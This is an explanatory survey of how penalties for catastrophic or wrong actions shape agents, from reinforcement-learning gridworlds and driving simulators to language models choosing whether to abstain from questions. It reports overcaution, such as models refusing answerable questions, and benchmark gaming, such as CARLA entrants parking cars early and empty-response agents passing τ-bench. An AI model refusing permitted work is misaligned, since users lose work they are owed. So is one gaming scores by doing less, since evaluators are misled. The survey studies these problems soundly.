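Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods, Q-learning (from 1989) and SARSA (from 1994). Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the agent makes move a in cell s. After each move the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a new cell s′, and adjusts the estimate towards a target:

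- in Q-learning, r plus the highest Q(s′, a′) of any move a′;
- in SARSA, r plus Q(s′, a′) for the move a′ that the agent actually makes next.

Q-learning thus values each cell as if the agent will make no more random moves. Such an agent would never fall, so the edge is the best route whether a fall loses 100 points or a million. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that SARSA takes the random moves into account. An agent that takes ten steps along the edge, each with a 2.5 per cent risk of losing 100 points, loses 25 points on average. It can avoid that loss by walking four extra steps, so SARSA learns the longer route.

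During training, SARSA scored roughly −25 points per episode (one journey to the goal, including any falls) and Q-learning roughly −50, because the Q-learning agent kept falling off the edge. If both agents then stopped exploring, Q-learning would do better, scoring −13 on the short route compared with SARSA's −17 on the top row. SARSA's route is overly cautious for an agent that no longer makes random moves, though it suits one that still does. Sutton and Barto add that both methods would end up on the short route if the agents gradually stopped making random moves during training.

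The example compares learning methods under a single penalty, so it does not show the effect of a larger one. Agents can also learn to take the detour when the penalty is small. In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), the agent lost only 5 points for a fall and 1 for a step. With the same 10 per cent of random moves, a variant of SARSA still quickly learned to avoid the cliff.

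Neither agent stops moving, because each loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal. In the grid used by Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, a fall does end the game, but the agent can sacrifice points to move more carefully. At care level c, it moves in the intended direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c), so each extra level halves the chance of losing control. Under the best policy they calculated with 14 levels available, the agent moves more carefully near the cliff and often steps away from the edge. They kept the penalty fixed, but their example shows that an agent able to trade points for safety can respond to a severe penalty without giving up.

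### Raising the penalty in SafeLife

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* provides more direct evidence by comparing agents trained on the same tasks under different penalties. The tasks come from SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, change or die out according to fixed rules. The agent should complete its task without damaging the green patterns around it. Such damage is called a side effect, and a coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty for it. Unlike an instant-loss move, damage lowers the score gradually and does not end the game.

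In one task, where the agent had to remove patterns, small penalties barely changed its task reward or the damage it did. Once the penalty weight λ passed about 0.35, task reward fell quickly, and damage soon dropped to nearly zero. Weights & Biases concludes that the agent had given up reward to act safely.

No intermediate setting produced an agent that worked both well and safely. Around the threshold, agents earned less task reward and did more damage than agents trained under smaller penalties. They would have scored higher under their own larger penalty by copying those agents, so they had not found the best policy for it. This suggests that the penalty also made the task harder to learn.

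A second task, creating new patterns, was harder because green patterns were often in the way. Agents achieved either a moderately high task reward or low damage, but never both. The evaluators combined the results in one score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

Here length is the number of steps taken. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero. An agent that completes half the task in 1,000 steps earns 37.5 points, but side effects of about 0.19 would cancel those points. Every trained agent scored below zero, and therefore below the do-nothing baseline.

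In pattern removal, by contrast, agents tended to earn positive scores. An agent that gives up on that task would score about zero, so agents trained with λ well above 0.35 were overly cautious by the evaluators' measure.

In the third task, the agent had to reach an exit through either a region of fragile green patterns or one of yellow patterns, where new random growth soon repaired any damage. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but it remained substantial, and the agent did not reliably learn to take the yellow route under a penalty of any size. The penalty gave the agent a reason to avoid fragile patterns, but the agent did not learn from it which patterns were fragile.

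### Two causes of passive play

A trained agent may become passive because inaction is the best policy under its penalty, or because early punishment stops it from practising, so it never learns the skill that would make acting safe.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for success and loses 9 for a catastrophe, and practice would cut its risk of catastrophe from 40 to 2 per cent. At first it loses points on average when it acts, so it soon learns to do nothing and never gets the practice that would make acting worthwhile. Its passivity in this case is a failure of learning, but if a catastrophe lost it 99 points, doing nothing would be the best policy even after practice.

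An agent trained under a large penalty may become passive because it has had too little practice or because the penalty itself favours inaction. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but researchers can distinguish them by starting a second training run, under the same penalty, from an agent that already has the skill. If that agent keeps acting, the first agent's passivity came from too little practice. If it also learns to stop acting, the passivity came from the penalty.

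The driving experiments in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) illustrate both causes. The paper points out that when other traffic reacts to the car, standing still is the best policy under a reward made up only of penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In an earlier study with such a reward, the car learned to drive only because it also imitated human drivers and because recorded traffic would crash into it if it stood still.

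Jaeger and colleagues mainly compared two reward functions that do reward driving. The complex one came from Roach, a driving agent from 2021, and added up separate rewards for the car's speed, position and direction. The simple one rewarded each percentage point of the route completed, up to 100. It reduced that reward when the car committed a minor violation such as speeding, and ended the episode after a major one such as a collision.

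They trained agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, and measured the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The mini-batch size is how many steps of experience the agent learns from in each update. The table gives averages over five training runs:

| Training reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex (Roach) | 34 | 2 |
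| Simple | 21 | 38 |

With the complex reward and the larger mini-batch, the car failed to drive on many routes. A stationary car still earned good rewards for position and direction, though it lost some for speed. By the end of training, the agent had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. The same reward had produced a much better driver with the smaller mini-batch, so Jaeger and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent getting stuck in a mediocre policy during training. They suggest that larger mini-batches smooth out the updates and make such a policy harder to escape.

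The complex reward also encouraged waiting. At a red light the ideal speed was zero, so a stationary car earned the full speed reward without risking a collision. Lights in the simulator were red for much longer than they were green, and some agents learned to stay still through the green and collect more reward at the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights. This passivity came mainly from the reward for standing still, so a smaller collision penalty would not necessarily have fixed it.

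Under the simple reward, colliding or running a red light deducts only 1 extra point. The larger loss comes from not finishing the route, since a car that crashes halfway also misses the remaining 50 points. Jaeger and colleagues advise keeping the extra deduction small so that a beginner isn't penalized for starting to drive, which is the problem Knox and colleagues described with their parked car. The advice is a design principle, since Jaeger and colleagues did not compare agents trained with larger deductions.

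The way an episode begins can also prevent passive play. Jaeger and colleagues trained another agent in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, with a reward that added terms for comfort, keeping to the speed limit and avoiding imminent collisions. A parked car satisfies all three, but episodes in nuPlan start with the car already moving at the speed of the recorded human driver, so the agent could not avoid driving. The new reward raised the agent's score by about 2.5 points, to over 93 out of 100. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same reward worsened performance because agents got stuck not driving. The simulators differ in other ways, so the starting speed may not be the only reason for the different results.

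### A timid phase in Hanabi

An agent can also become passive early in training and later recover. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, used strict scoring to train agents on a simplified two-player version of Hanabi in which players can see their own cards.

At first the agents played many bad cards and lost every life. They soon learned to place about five cards before losing, probably the five 1s, but still scored zero. After about 50,000 rounds of training, agents trained with vanilla policy gradient, a basic reinforcement learning method, mostly discarded and seldom played a card. Grooten and colleagues describe them as "scared" to play. Later these agents played more often, until playing became their most common action. They also learned that keeping one life was enough to protect the score.

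By the end of training, these agents averaged 23.7 points out of 25 and almost never scored zero. Their earlier timid play cannot have been the best policy under the scoring rule. A player who sees their own cards can tell exactly which ones are safe to play, so a skilled team can score points without risking a life.

Scoring lost games as zero may have caused the timid phase, but the experiment does not establish this. Grooten and colleagues mention partial scoring but did not train agents with it. They also gave the agents extra rewards that encouraged them to play cards, so it is unclear whether the agents would have recovered as quickly, or at all, without those rewards.

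### Changing caution after training

Developers can also adjust an agent's caution without retraining it. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) first trained an agent in varied simulations to predict the results of its actions. They then moved it to an unfamiliar setting, where it used those predictions to plan. In one task, a simulated car had to turn right at a corner, and the episode ended if the car touched the edge of the road. The agent had trained with narrow cars and had to drive wider ones.

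The agent used five prediction models and a caution threshold, β. For each point on a planned path, the planner counted how many models predicted a probability of catastrophe above β. Under the published formula, it subtracted 10,000 points from the plan's value for each such model and added only 100 for completing the turn. The penalty was so large that the agent's caution depended mostly on which risks exceeded β. If three models predicted a 30 per cent risk, the planner subtracted 30,000 points at β = 0.25 and nothing at β = 0.5.

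Zhang and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.25, the most cautious setting, the car often did not turn at all, and it sometimes hit other road edges that it had not encountered during practice. At 0.75, it hit the edge most often as car width increased. The 0.5 threshold worked best overall. Lower thresholds did not always reduce catastrophes, and in two of the other three tasks (balancing a pole and rotating balls in a robotic hand), all three thresholds performed about equally well.

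Moderate caution helped the agent complete the turn. Of the agents tested with the widest car, only the one with β = 0.5 succeeded. With a somewhat narrower car, the agent drove more slowly and took a wider turn when the penalty was on, but clipped the corner when it planned with the same models and no penalty. The least cautious setting did best for cars within the range of widths the agent had practised with. Zhang and colleagues had expected this, because an agent needs less caution in conditions it already knows.

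## People and language models told the size of the penalty

The Codenames models were not told the 25-turn score, so their games could not show how an agent responds to a penalty it knows about. Researchers can test this by telling players the penalty and then changing it. Psychologists and economists study people with games in which one bad move ends the round, and researchers have since given some of these games to language models. The most direct evidence about language models comes from question-answering tests that state how many points a wrong answer loses.

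### Three games for people

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which Lejuez and colleagues introduced in 2002, a player pumps up a balloon on a screen and earns a small sum for each pump, often 1 cent. The player can stop and bank the money at any time, but a burst balloon pays nothing. In the version used in *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment*, pump number i bursts the balloon with probability 1/(129 − i). The risk is 1/128 on the first pump and 1/65 on the 64th, and the 128th pump always bursts the balloon. A player who plans k pumps therefore earns an average of

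k(1 − k/128) cents

which is highest at 64 pumps.

Players often have to learn these odds themselves. In *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use*, for example, they received no precise information about the risk of a burst. Someone who stops after 20 pumps may be cautious, or may wrongly believe that most balloons burst early. *Clinical Depression and Punishment Sensitivity on the BART* removes this ambiguity by telling players the range of burst points and that 64 pumps is the best plan.

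The balloon game has no separate loss penalty. Raising the pay from 1 cent to 5 cents per pump multiplies both the gain from each pump and the loss from a burst by five, so the best plan is still 64 pumps.

The bomb-box game has the same structure, and the best choice is again to open half the boxes. Crosetto and Filippin ran their experiment with 1,559 people in Jena in 2012. They excluded 20 players who opened no boxes, one box or all 100, treating these choices as mistakes. A player who opens no boxes is guaranteed a payment of zero, and so gives up a chance of winning without avoiding any loss.

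Only the amount at stake and the money players already had significantly affected their choices. Crosetto and Filippin raised the stakes by doubling the payment per box from 10 to 20 cents. This also doubled the earnings the bomb could destroy, so the change did not isolate the effect of a larger penalty.

In the Columbia Card Task (Figner and colleagues, 2009), the player sees 32 face-down cards, most of which earn points. Turning over a loss card ends the round and also deducts a fixed number of points. Before each round, the player learns the value of a winning card, the size of the deduction and the number of loss cards. *A Censored Mixture Model for Modeling Risk Taking* describes a round in which a player turned over ten cards worth 30 points each and then a loss card worth −750, for a total of −450.

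Another card is worth turning only if its risk is below the break-even risk, g/(g + L), where g is the value of a winning card and L is the deduction for a loss card. Points already earned do not affect this decision because the player keeps them either way. With one loss card in the deck, the risk is 1/32 on the first card and rises as safe cards are removed. The losses in this table are those used in *Deliberative and Affective Risky Decisions in Teenagers*, and the winning cards earn 30 points:

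| Points lost on the loss card | Break-even risk | Best number of cards to turn |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10.7% | 23 |
| 500 | 5.7% | 15 |
| 750 | 3.8% | 6 |

The player who lost 750 points on the eleventh card had therefore already turned too many cards. If winning cards earned only 10 points each, the best choice with a 750-point loss would be to turn no cards.

Adolescents in *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers* chose fewer cards when the deck contained more loss cards, so they responded to the announced chance of losing. But the loss was always 250 points, so the experiment did not test whether they would also respond to a larger loss.

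### What a stopped game hides

A burst balloon shows only that the player was willing to pump at least as many times as they did before it burst. Suppose a player always plans 64 pumps. Half the balloons burst before the player finishes, after an average of about 32 pumps, so the player's average over all balloons is only about 48.

Researchers often average the pumps on only the balloons that did not burst, as in *The CogBIAS longitudinal study protocol*. This gives the correct answer of 64 for a player who plans 64 pumps for every balloon. Another player might plan 32 pumps for half the balloons and 96 for the rest. Three quarters of the 32-pump balloons survive and only one quarter of the 96-pump balloons do, so the average over surviving balloons is 48, even though the player planned an average of 64. Averages over won Codenames games have a similar flaw.

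Asking players for their plan in advance solves the problem. In the automatic version of the balloon game, the player enters a target number of pumps before the balloon inflates. *Event-related potentials in response to feedback following risk-taking* describes a "cold" version of the card game, in which the player chooses a number of cards and learns the result only after the whole task. The "hot" version reveals each card immediately. *Effects of cannabidiol on risky decision-making and autonomic function* uses a "warm" version, in which players pick cards one at a time but see them only after the last pick.

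The original hot version also avoided most early endings, but by always putting the loss cards last, according to *Deliberative and Affective Risky Decisions in Teenagers*. Players could turn over nearly the whole deck without losing, so the risk they had been told about was false.

Crosetto and Filippin also tested whether immediate results change how people play. They made the bomb explode as soon as the player collected it, and found no significant effect on choices.

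### Language models in similar games

*CogBench* (2024) adapted the balloon game for language models, using three kinds of balloon whose first pump carries a risk of 1/8, 1/32 or 1/128. If the risk rises as in the original game, the best plans are 4, 16 and 64 pumps. A model that adapts should pump the safer balloons more, instead of pumping all three about equally out of habit.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, gave the balloon and card games to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering to alter each model's internal activity while it played, and also had it answer questionnaires about its attitude to risk. Steering based on descriptions of a risk-taking personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but the choices in none of 40, so a model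 that describes itself as bold may not take more risks in the games than it did before.

By contrast, steering based on a model's own past choices changed play in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaires. When Kocielnik and colleagues applied steering from one game to the other, only 7 per cent of the effect remained. This is evidence against a single internal setting that governs caution in both games, but it does not show whether the models would turn fewer cards if the stated loss were larger.

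Other tasks suggest that models have fairly stable habits. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players see the odds and decide how much to bet. People bet more as the odds improved, while the models' bets changed less. Two models bet around 90 per cent of what they had at all odds. The most cautious model usually bet less than 30 per cent, though it bet noticeably more when the risk was low.

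A player who always bets the same amount may still have considered the odds. If a winning bet adds as much to the score as a losing bet subtracts, a player who wants the highest average score should bet the maximum whenever the chance of winning is above one half. The two boldest models came close to that policy, and both matched or exceeded people's total scores.

Five of the six models that Sun and colleagues tested kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, across drone, triage and investment tasks. Grok 4, the exception, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. All six generally chose safer actions when they reported a higher risk. None of the tasks included an instant loss, so they did not test how models respond to a penalty for one.

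### The confidence rule

Questions with a penalty for wrong answers are a simpler test. The passive move is to say "I don't know". A wrong answer is less drastic than an instant-loss move because the questions continue, but each question involves the same kind of choice.

The confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose stating with each question follows from the break-even rule. For a threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention 0. The break-even risk of error is then 1/(1 + t/(1 − t)), which simplifies to 1 − t, so answering improves the expected score only if the model's confidence is greater than t. Thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for 75 per cent, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 journal version.)

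Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and NEET, already use such penalties, and the American SAT used to. Students who know the rule can work out when a guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking whether a model does the same by comparing its accuracy and error rate at several thresholds. This check does not require the model to report its confidence.

### Stating the penalty is often not enough

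In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used multiple-choice questions with four options and varied the points for right and wrong answers. Refusing to answer always scored zero.

Each model answered under several kinds of prompt. One gave the question without mentioning scores or refusal. Another stated the scoring rule and allowed the model to refuse. A third, called prompt chaining, split the task into three requests, in which the model answered the question, estimated the chance that its answer was right, and then used that estimate and the scoring rule to decide whether to submit the answer.

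The table gives average scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A score of 1 means every answer was correct, and a model that refused every question would score 0.

| Points for right / wrong | Confidence needed to answer | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Three separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | 89% | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| +1 / −4 | 80% | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
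| +4 / −1 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| +8 / −1 | 11% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Stating the rule helped only slightly when the penalty was large. Under the two lenient rules, the models should have answered every question, since even a blind guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right. They refused some anyway and lost points. Prompt chaining greatly improved the scores under large penalties but made this unnecessary caution worse.

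The models could usually apply the rule when that was all they had to do. In one extreme setting, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. Under these scores, the models refused only 6 to 42 per cent of GPQA questions, but they refused 93 to 99 per cent of the time when the task was a pure gamble on one of four boxes. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about expected scores but often fail to do so while also answering a question and judging their confidence.

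With prompt chaining, GPT-4o clearly adapted to the size of the penalty. Its GPQA score was −1.12 with a penalty of 4 but −0.05 with a penalty of 8. The same answers would have scored lower under the larger penalty, so it must have submitted fewer wrong answers. A test with only one penalty could not have shown this, because a score near zero could also come from a model that always refuses to answer.

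Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate requests. When the prompt stated the rule and the penalty was 8, they scored −1.74 and −1.41 on GPQA. Splitting the task into separate requests (prompt chaining) raised these scores to −0.52 and −0.23, still worse than refusing every question.

Newer models can make the same mistake. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent confident. The models almost never abstained, even on the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

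Wang and colleagues then applied the confidence rule themselves, using the confidence each model had reported. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised all ten models' average scores, after adjusting for the size of the penalty. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. The reported confidence was therefore useful, but the models had not been acting on it. All ten still scored below a model that always abstains, because their reported confidence was often too high.

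Some larger models do respond to the stated rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that the four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as the confidence threshold rose. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more at higher thresholds but did not follow the thresholds closely. GPT-4o declined 47 per cent of questions even when it needed only 10 per cent confidence to answer. These studies may have found more adaptation than Wang and colleagues did because they used different models and questions.

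### Wording can matter more than the penalty

A model that abstains often is not necessarily following the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. Some prompts gave only the scoring rule, and others added a line telling the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

| Stated threshold | Scoring rule only | With the added line |
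|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The added line increased abstention by about 70 percentage points at each threshold, while raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent slightly reduced abstention. Four other models also barely responded to the threshold, although they abstained on only 38 to 66 per cent of questions with the added line. The result is therefore not explained by abstention rates above 90 per cent leaving little room for an increase.

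When given only the scoring rule, models sometimes made inconsistent decisions across thresholds. A model that declines a question at a 50 per cent threshold should not answer it at 90 per cent unless its confidence has changed. Such inconsistencies affected an average of 13.5 per cent of questions, and about 40 per cent for the worst model.

The added line also made the models overly cautious at the 50 per cent threshold, where they answered only 7 per cent of the questions. Moon then had the models answer every question and judge whether each answer was right, converted those judgements into probabilities, and applied the threshold outside the model. With this method, the models answered 46 per cent of the questions with 71 per cent accuracy, and scored higher. The method also led to more caution as the penalty grew, with 17 per cent of the questions answered at the 75 per cent threshold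 and 4 per cent at 90 per cent.

Moon used correct answers from the same question set to convert the judgements into probabilities. When the conversion was based on a different set of questions, the method sometimes scored worse than always abstaining.

Poor estimates of confidence do not fully explain why the models ignored the threshold. In another experiment, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to submit it. At a stated probability of 70 per cent, for example, the model should submit the answer under a 50 per cent threshold but not under a 90 per cent one. The 12 models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

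Two somewhat larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, they abstained only about 3 percentage points more often after the threshold was raised from 50 to 90 per cent. As with the pure gamble in the study by Wu and colleagues, success with known odds did not carry over to ordinary questions.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) used questions with the correct option removed, so every answer was wrong. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer and deducted 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. Moon reports that an instruction to abstain affected the models more than the size of the penalty did.

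### Training models to follow a stated threshold

A model trained to abstain will not necessarily adjust to a new penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty produces only one balance between accuracy and the number of questions answered. One earlier project therefore trained a separate model for each penalty.

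Moon instead trained a single model, OLMo 3 7B, on prompts that stated a threshold of either 50 or 90 per cent. The trained model answered 31 per cent of questions at the 50 per cent threshold. It should have answered more at a threshold of 30 per cent, which it had not seen in training, but it answered only 17 per cent.

Training on four thresholds (30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent) worked better. The model learned to abstain more under larger penalties, answering 64 per cent of questions at a threshold of 30 per cent, 27 per cent at 50 per cent and 5 per cent at 75 per cent. But when "Keep your reply to a few words", an instruction unrelated to the penalty, was added to the prompt, the model answered 93 per cent of questions.

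## Public benchmarks where doing less scored well

A penalty stated in a prompt often has little effect on a language model, but developers competing on a leaderboard have good reason to study its scoring formula. In the 2024 CARLA driving challenge, the two leading teams found that their simulated cars scored higher by parking after one or two kilometres of a ten-kilometre route. The organisers changed the formula in March 2025 to stop this. Some tests of software agents have also given credit for doing nothing, because their checks could not distinguish an idle agent from a careful one.

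### How the CARLA formula worked

The CARLA Autonomous Driving Leaderboard ranks programs that drive a simulated car along set routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score for a route as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction factor. The factor starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a penalty: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

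A collision takes away a share of all the points the car has earned, so the car loses more the further it has driven. Hitting a vehicle takes away 4 points if the car has 10, and 20 points if it has 50. The possible loss also grows with every step in the bomb-box game, but a collision is not an instant loss because the route continues.

Suppose a car commits infractions at an even rate of λ per full route, and each one multiplies its score by q. When it has completed a fraction R of the route, its score as a fraction of the maximum is

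R · q^(λR)

This rises at first and then falls. It peaks at

R = 1/(λ ln(1/q))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is greater than 1, the car should finish the route. A car that hits four vehicles per route has λ = 4 and q = 0.6, so it does best to stop after 49 per cent of the route. It then scores about 18 out of 100, compared with 13 for finishing.

This calculation allows fractions of a collision. If collisions instead happen at random, at the same average rate, some drives will have fewer collisions than average, and the average score becomes R · e^(−λ(1 − q)R). The best stopping point moves to 62.5 per cent of the route, where the average score is 23, compared with 20 for finishing. The advantage of stopping early is therefore smaller than in the first calculation.

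### Two teams that stopped early

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024), from the University of Tübingen, calculates the same peak for the team's own car. It combines all types of infraction into one number, the factor by which an average kilometre of driving multiplies the score. The team estimated this factor at 0.43 for its car, so an average kilometre cut the score by more than half. The best distance to drive was therefore −1/ln(0.43), or about 1.2 km. On the official test routes, which average 10.3 km, finishing would be the best policy only for a car with a factor above 0.907.

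The team's car actually stopped after 1.5 km. Zimmerlin (2024), in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, explains that the team chose this distance because early results suggested the secret test routes had fewer hazards than the routes used for the estimate. The car tracked its distance with its speed sensor, then set its target speed to zero. The simulator ended the route once the car had been still for 180 seconds, and the car kept its score.

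Zimmerlin and colleagues measured the effect on 20 public validation routes:

| Policy | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stop after 1 km | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

CARLA calculates the score for each route before averaging, so the last column is not the product of the other two. The same trained network drove in both cases, and stopping early raised its score fivefold while cutting the distance it covered by more than 80 per cent. PDM-Lite, a much better driver that reads the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, completed 92 per cent of the distance and scored 40.2 without stopping early.

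Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, describe the same tactic. Their car won the challenge's SENSORS track, in which entrants may not use a detailed map, with a score of 6.87. It stopped after a set distance, but only once it was steering almost straight, since other traffic might have hit a car parked in the middle of a junction. They submitted cars with four stopping distances:

| Stopping distance | Official driving score |
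|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

The choice of distance was less precise than these figures suggest. When Renz and colleagues later submitted the 2,100-metre car three more times, it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3. The 2,400-metre car scored 6.3, 6.3 and 4.8, so the two averages were almost equal. Luck may also explain part of the gap between 1,800 and 2,100 metres.

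CarLLaVA's team, which entered as LLM4AD, was named champion, and the Tübingen team was named runner-up (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!*).

Zimmerlin and colleagues suspect that stopping was more widespread, because every good entry completed less than about 18 per cent of the distance. They conclude that all of them stopped early, deliberately or in effect. However, low completion is weak evidence of a deliberate policy, since a car can also get stuck or leave its route. One competitor, Kyber-E2E, completed only 8.5 per cent, but the leaderboard never recorded it as blocked, which it would have done if the car had parked and waited.

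The two published accounts are still direct evidence that developers tune agents to a scoring rule. Haupt and colleagues had only deduced that a rational laboratory would do so. Neither network learned to drive more carefully. The developers added a stopping rule to each by hand, and each car drove as it otherwise would until that rule stopped it. The infraction factor rose because the cars drove less, so the increase does not show that they became safer per kilometre.

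### The new formula

CARLA acknowledged the problem when it announced version 2.1. Participants had worked out that the way to a high score was to stop partway, and the organisers wrote that such strategies "go against the spirit of the leaderboard". They kept the routes and hazards and changed the infraction factor. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, it is

1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

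where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for that type, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. The first infraction costs about as much as before, but repeated ones cost much less:

| Infraction | Factor after one, v2.0 | Factor after one, v2.1 | Factor after four, v2.0 | Factor after four, v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
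| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

If infractions again come at an even rate of λ per route, the score after a fraction R of the route is

R/(1 + cλR)

The slope of the score with distance is 1/(1 + cλR)², which is positive, so driving further always raises the score. The car that hits four vehicles per route now scores about 21 if it stops after 49 per cent of the route and 26 if it finishes. The average score also rises with distance if the collisions happen at random.

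Under the new rule, a very bad driver gains little by continuing. A car that hits 40 vehicles per route would score 2.6 after a tenth of the route and 3.4 at the end, so it would gain less than one point for driving ten times as far and causing ten times as many collisions. The rule still makes finishing worthwhile, even for a car too dangerous for real roads.

The new formula removes the advantage of choosing a stopping distance beforehand, but a car that keeps track of its own collisions could still gain by stopping after a lucky start. Suppose a car that averages four collisions per route has completed 70 per cent of a route without hitting anything. If it parks, it scores 70. If it continues, it will average 1.2 more collisions, and its average score will be about 64 if they happen at random.

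Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which divides the number of infractions by the distance driven before calculating the factor. At a steady infraction rate, the factor then stays constant and the score rises in proportion to distance. They also increased the penalty for each infraction to keep scores in a similar range. Under this rule, the car in their validation test scored 4.94 if it kept driving and 2.27 if it stopped after a kilometre, whereas the original rule had scored stopping higher.

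Shorter routes would also have reduced the problem. The best distance to drive before stopping depends on how often the car commits infractions, not on route length, so a car that should stop after 1.2 km should finish any shorter route. Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, uses 220 routes of about 150 metres each. The Tübingen team's system scored 84 out of 100 on it, although its training data included those towns.

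### Why the speed penalty did not prevent stopping

The leaderboard also penalizes a car for driving too slowly, but this did not stop cars from parking early. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* does not list slow driving as an infraction, but version 2.0 added a penalty for it. Each time the car completes a quarter of the route, the evaluator compares its speed with that of nearby vehicles. A large shortfall multiplies the score by 0.7 in version 2.0 and adds 0.4 to the sum in the formula in version 2.1.

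A car that drives slowly for the whole route can incur the penalty four times, leaving it with 24 per cent of its points under version 2.0 and 38 per cent under version 2.1. But a car that parks after 1.5 km of a 10 km route never completes the first quarter, so the penalty never applies. The rule discourages slow driving but doesn't affect a car that drives at normal speed and then stops for good.

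A car that never moves scores zero under both versions because it completes none of the route. In the training experiments of Jaeger and colleagues, by contrast, stationary cars earned reward. Under version 2.0, the best policy was to drive a short distance and then stop.

### An agent that returned nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer and use software tools to look up or change records in an airline's or a shop's database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent.

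The cause was a set of deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent should look up the ticket, recognize that the rules forbid the change and refuse. The benchmark judged success by comparing the final database with the correct one, and for these tasks the correct database was the original. An agent that did nothing therefore passed them. Impossible requests made up 38 per cent of the airline tasks but only 6 per cent of the retail tasks, so doing nothing scored much lower on the retail tasks.

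The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of these impossible tasks, because passing them all would have given it a score of at least 38 per cent even if it had completed none of the possible ones. It and the idle agent therefore passed different sets of tasks, which the overall pass rate doesn't show.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. Some of its questions have no answer, and the language model that graded the replies marked empty ones as correct.

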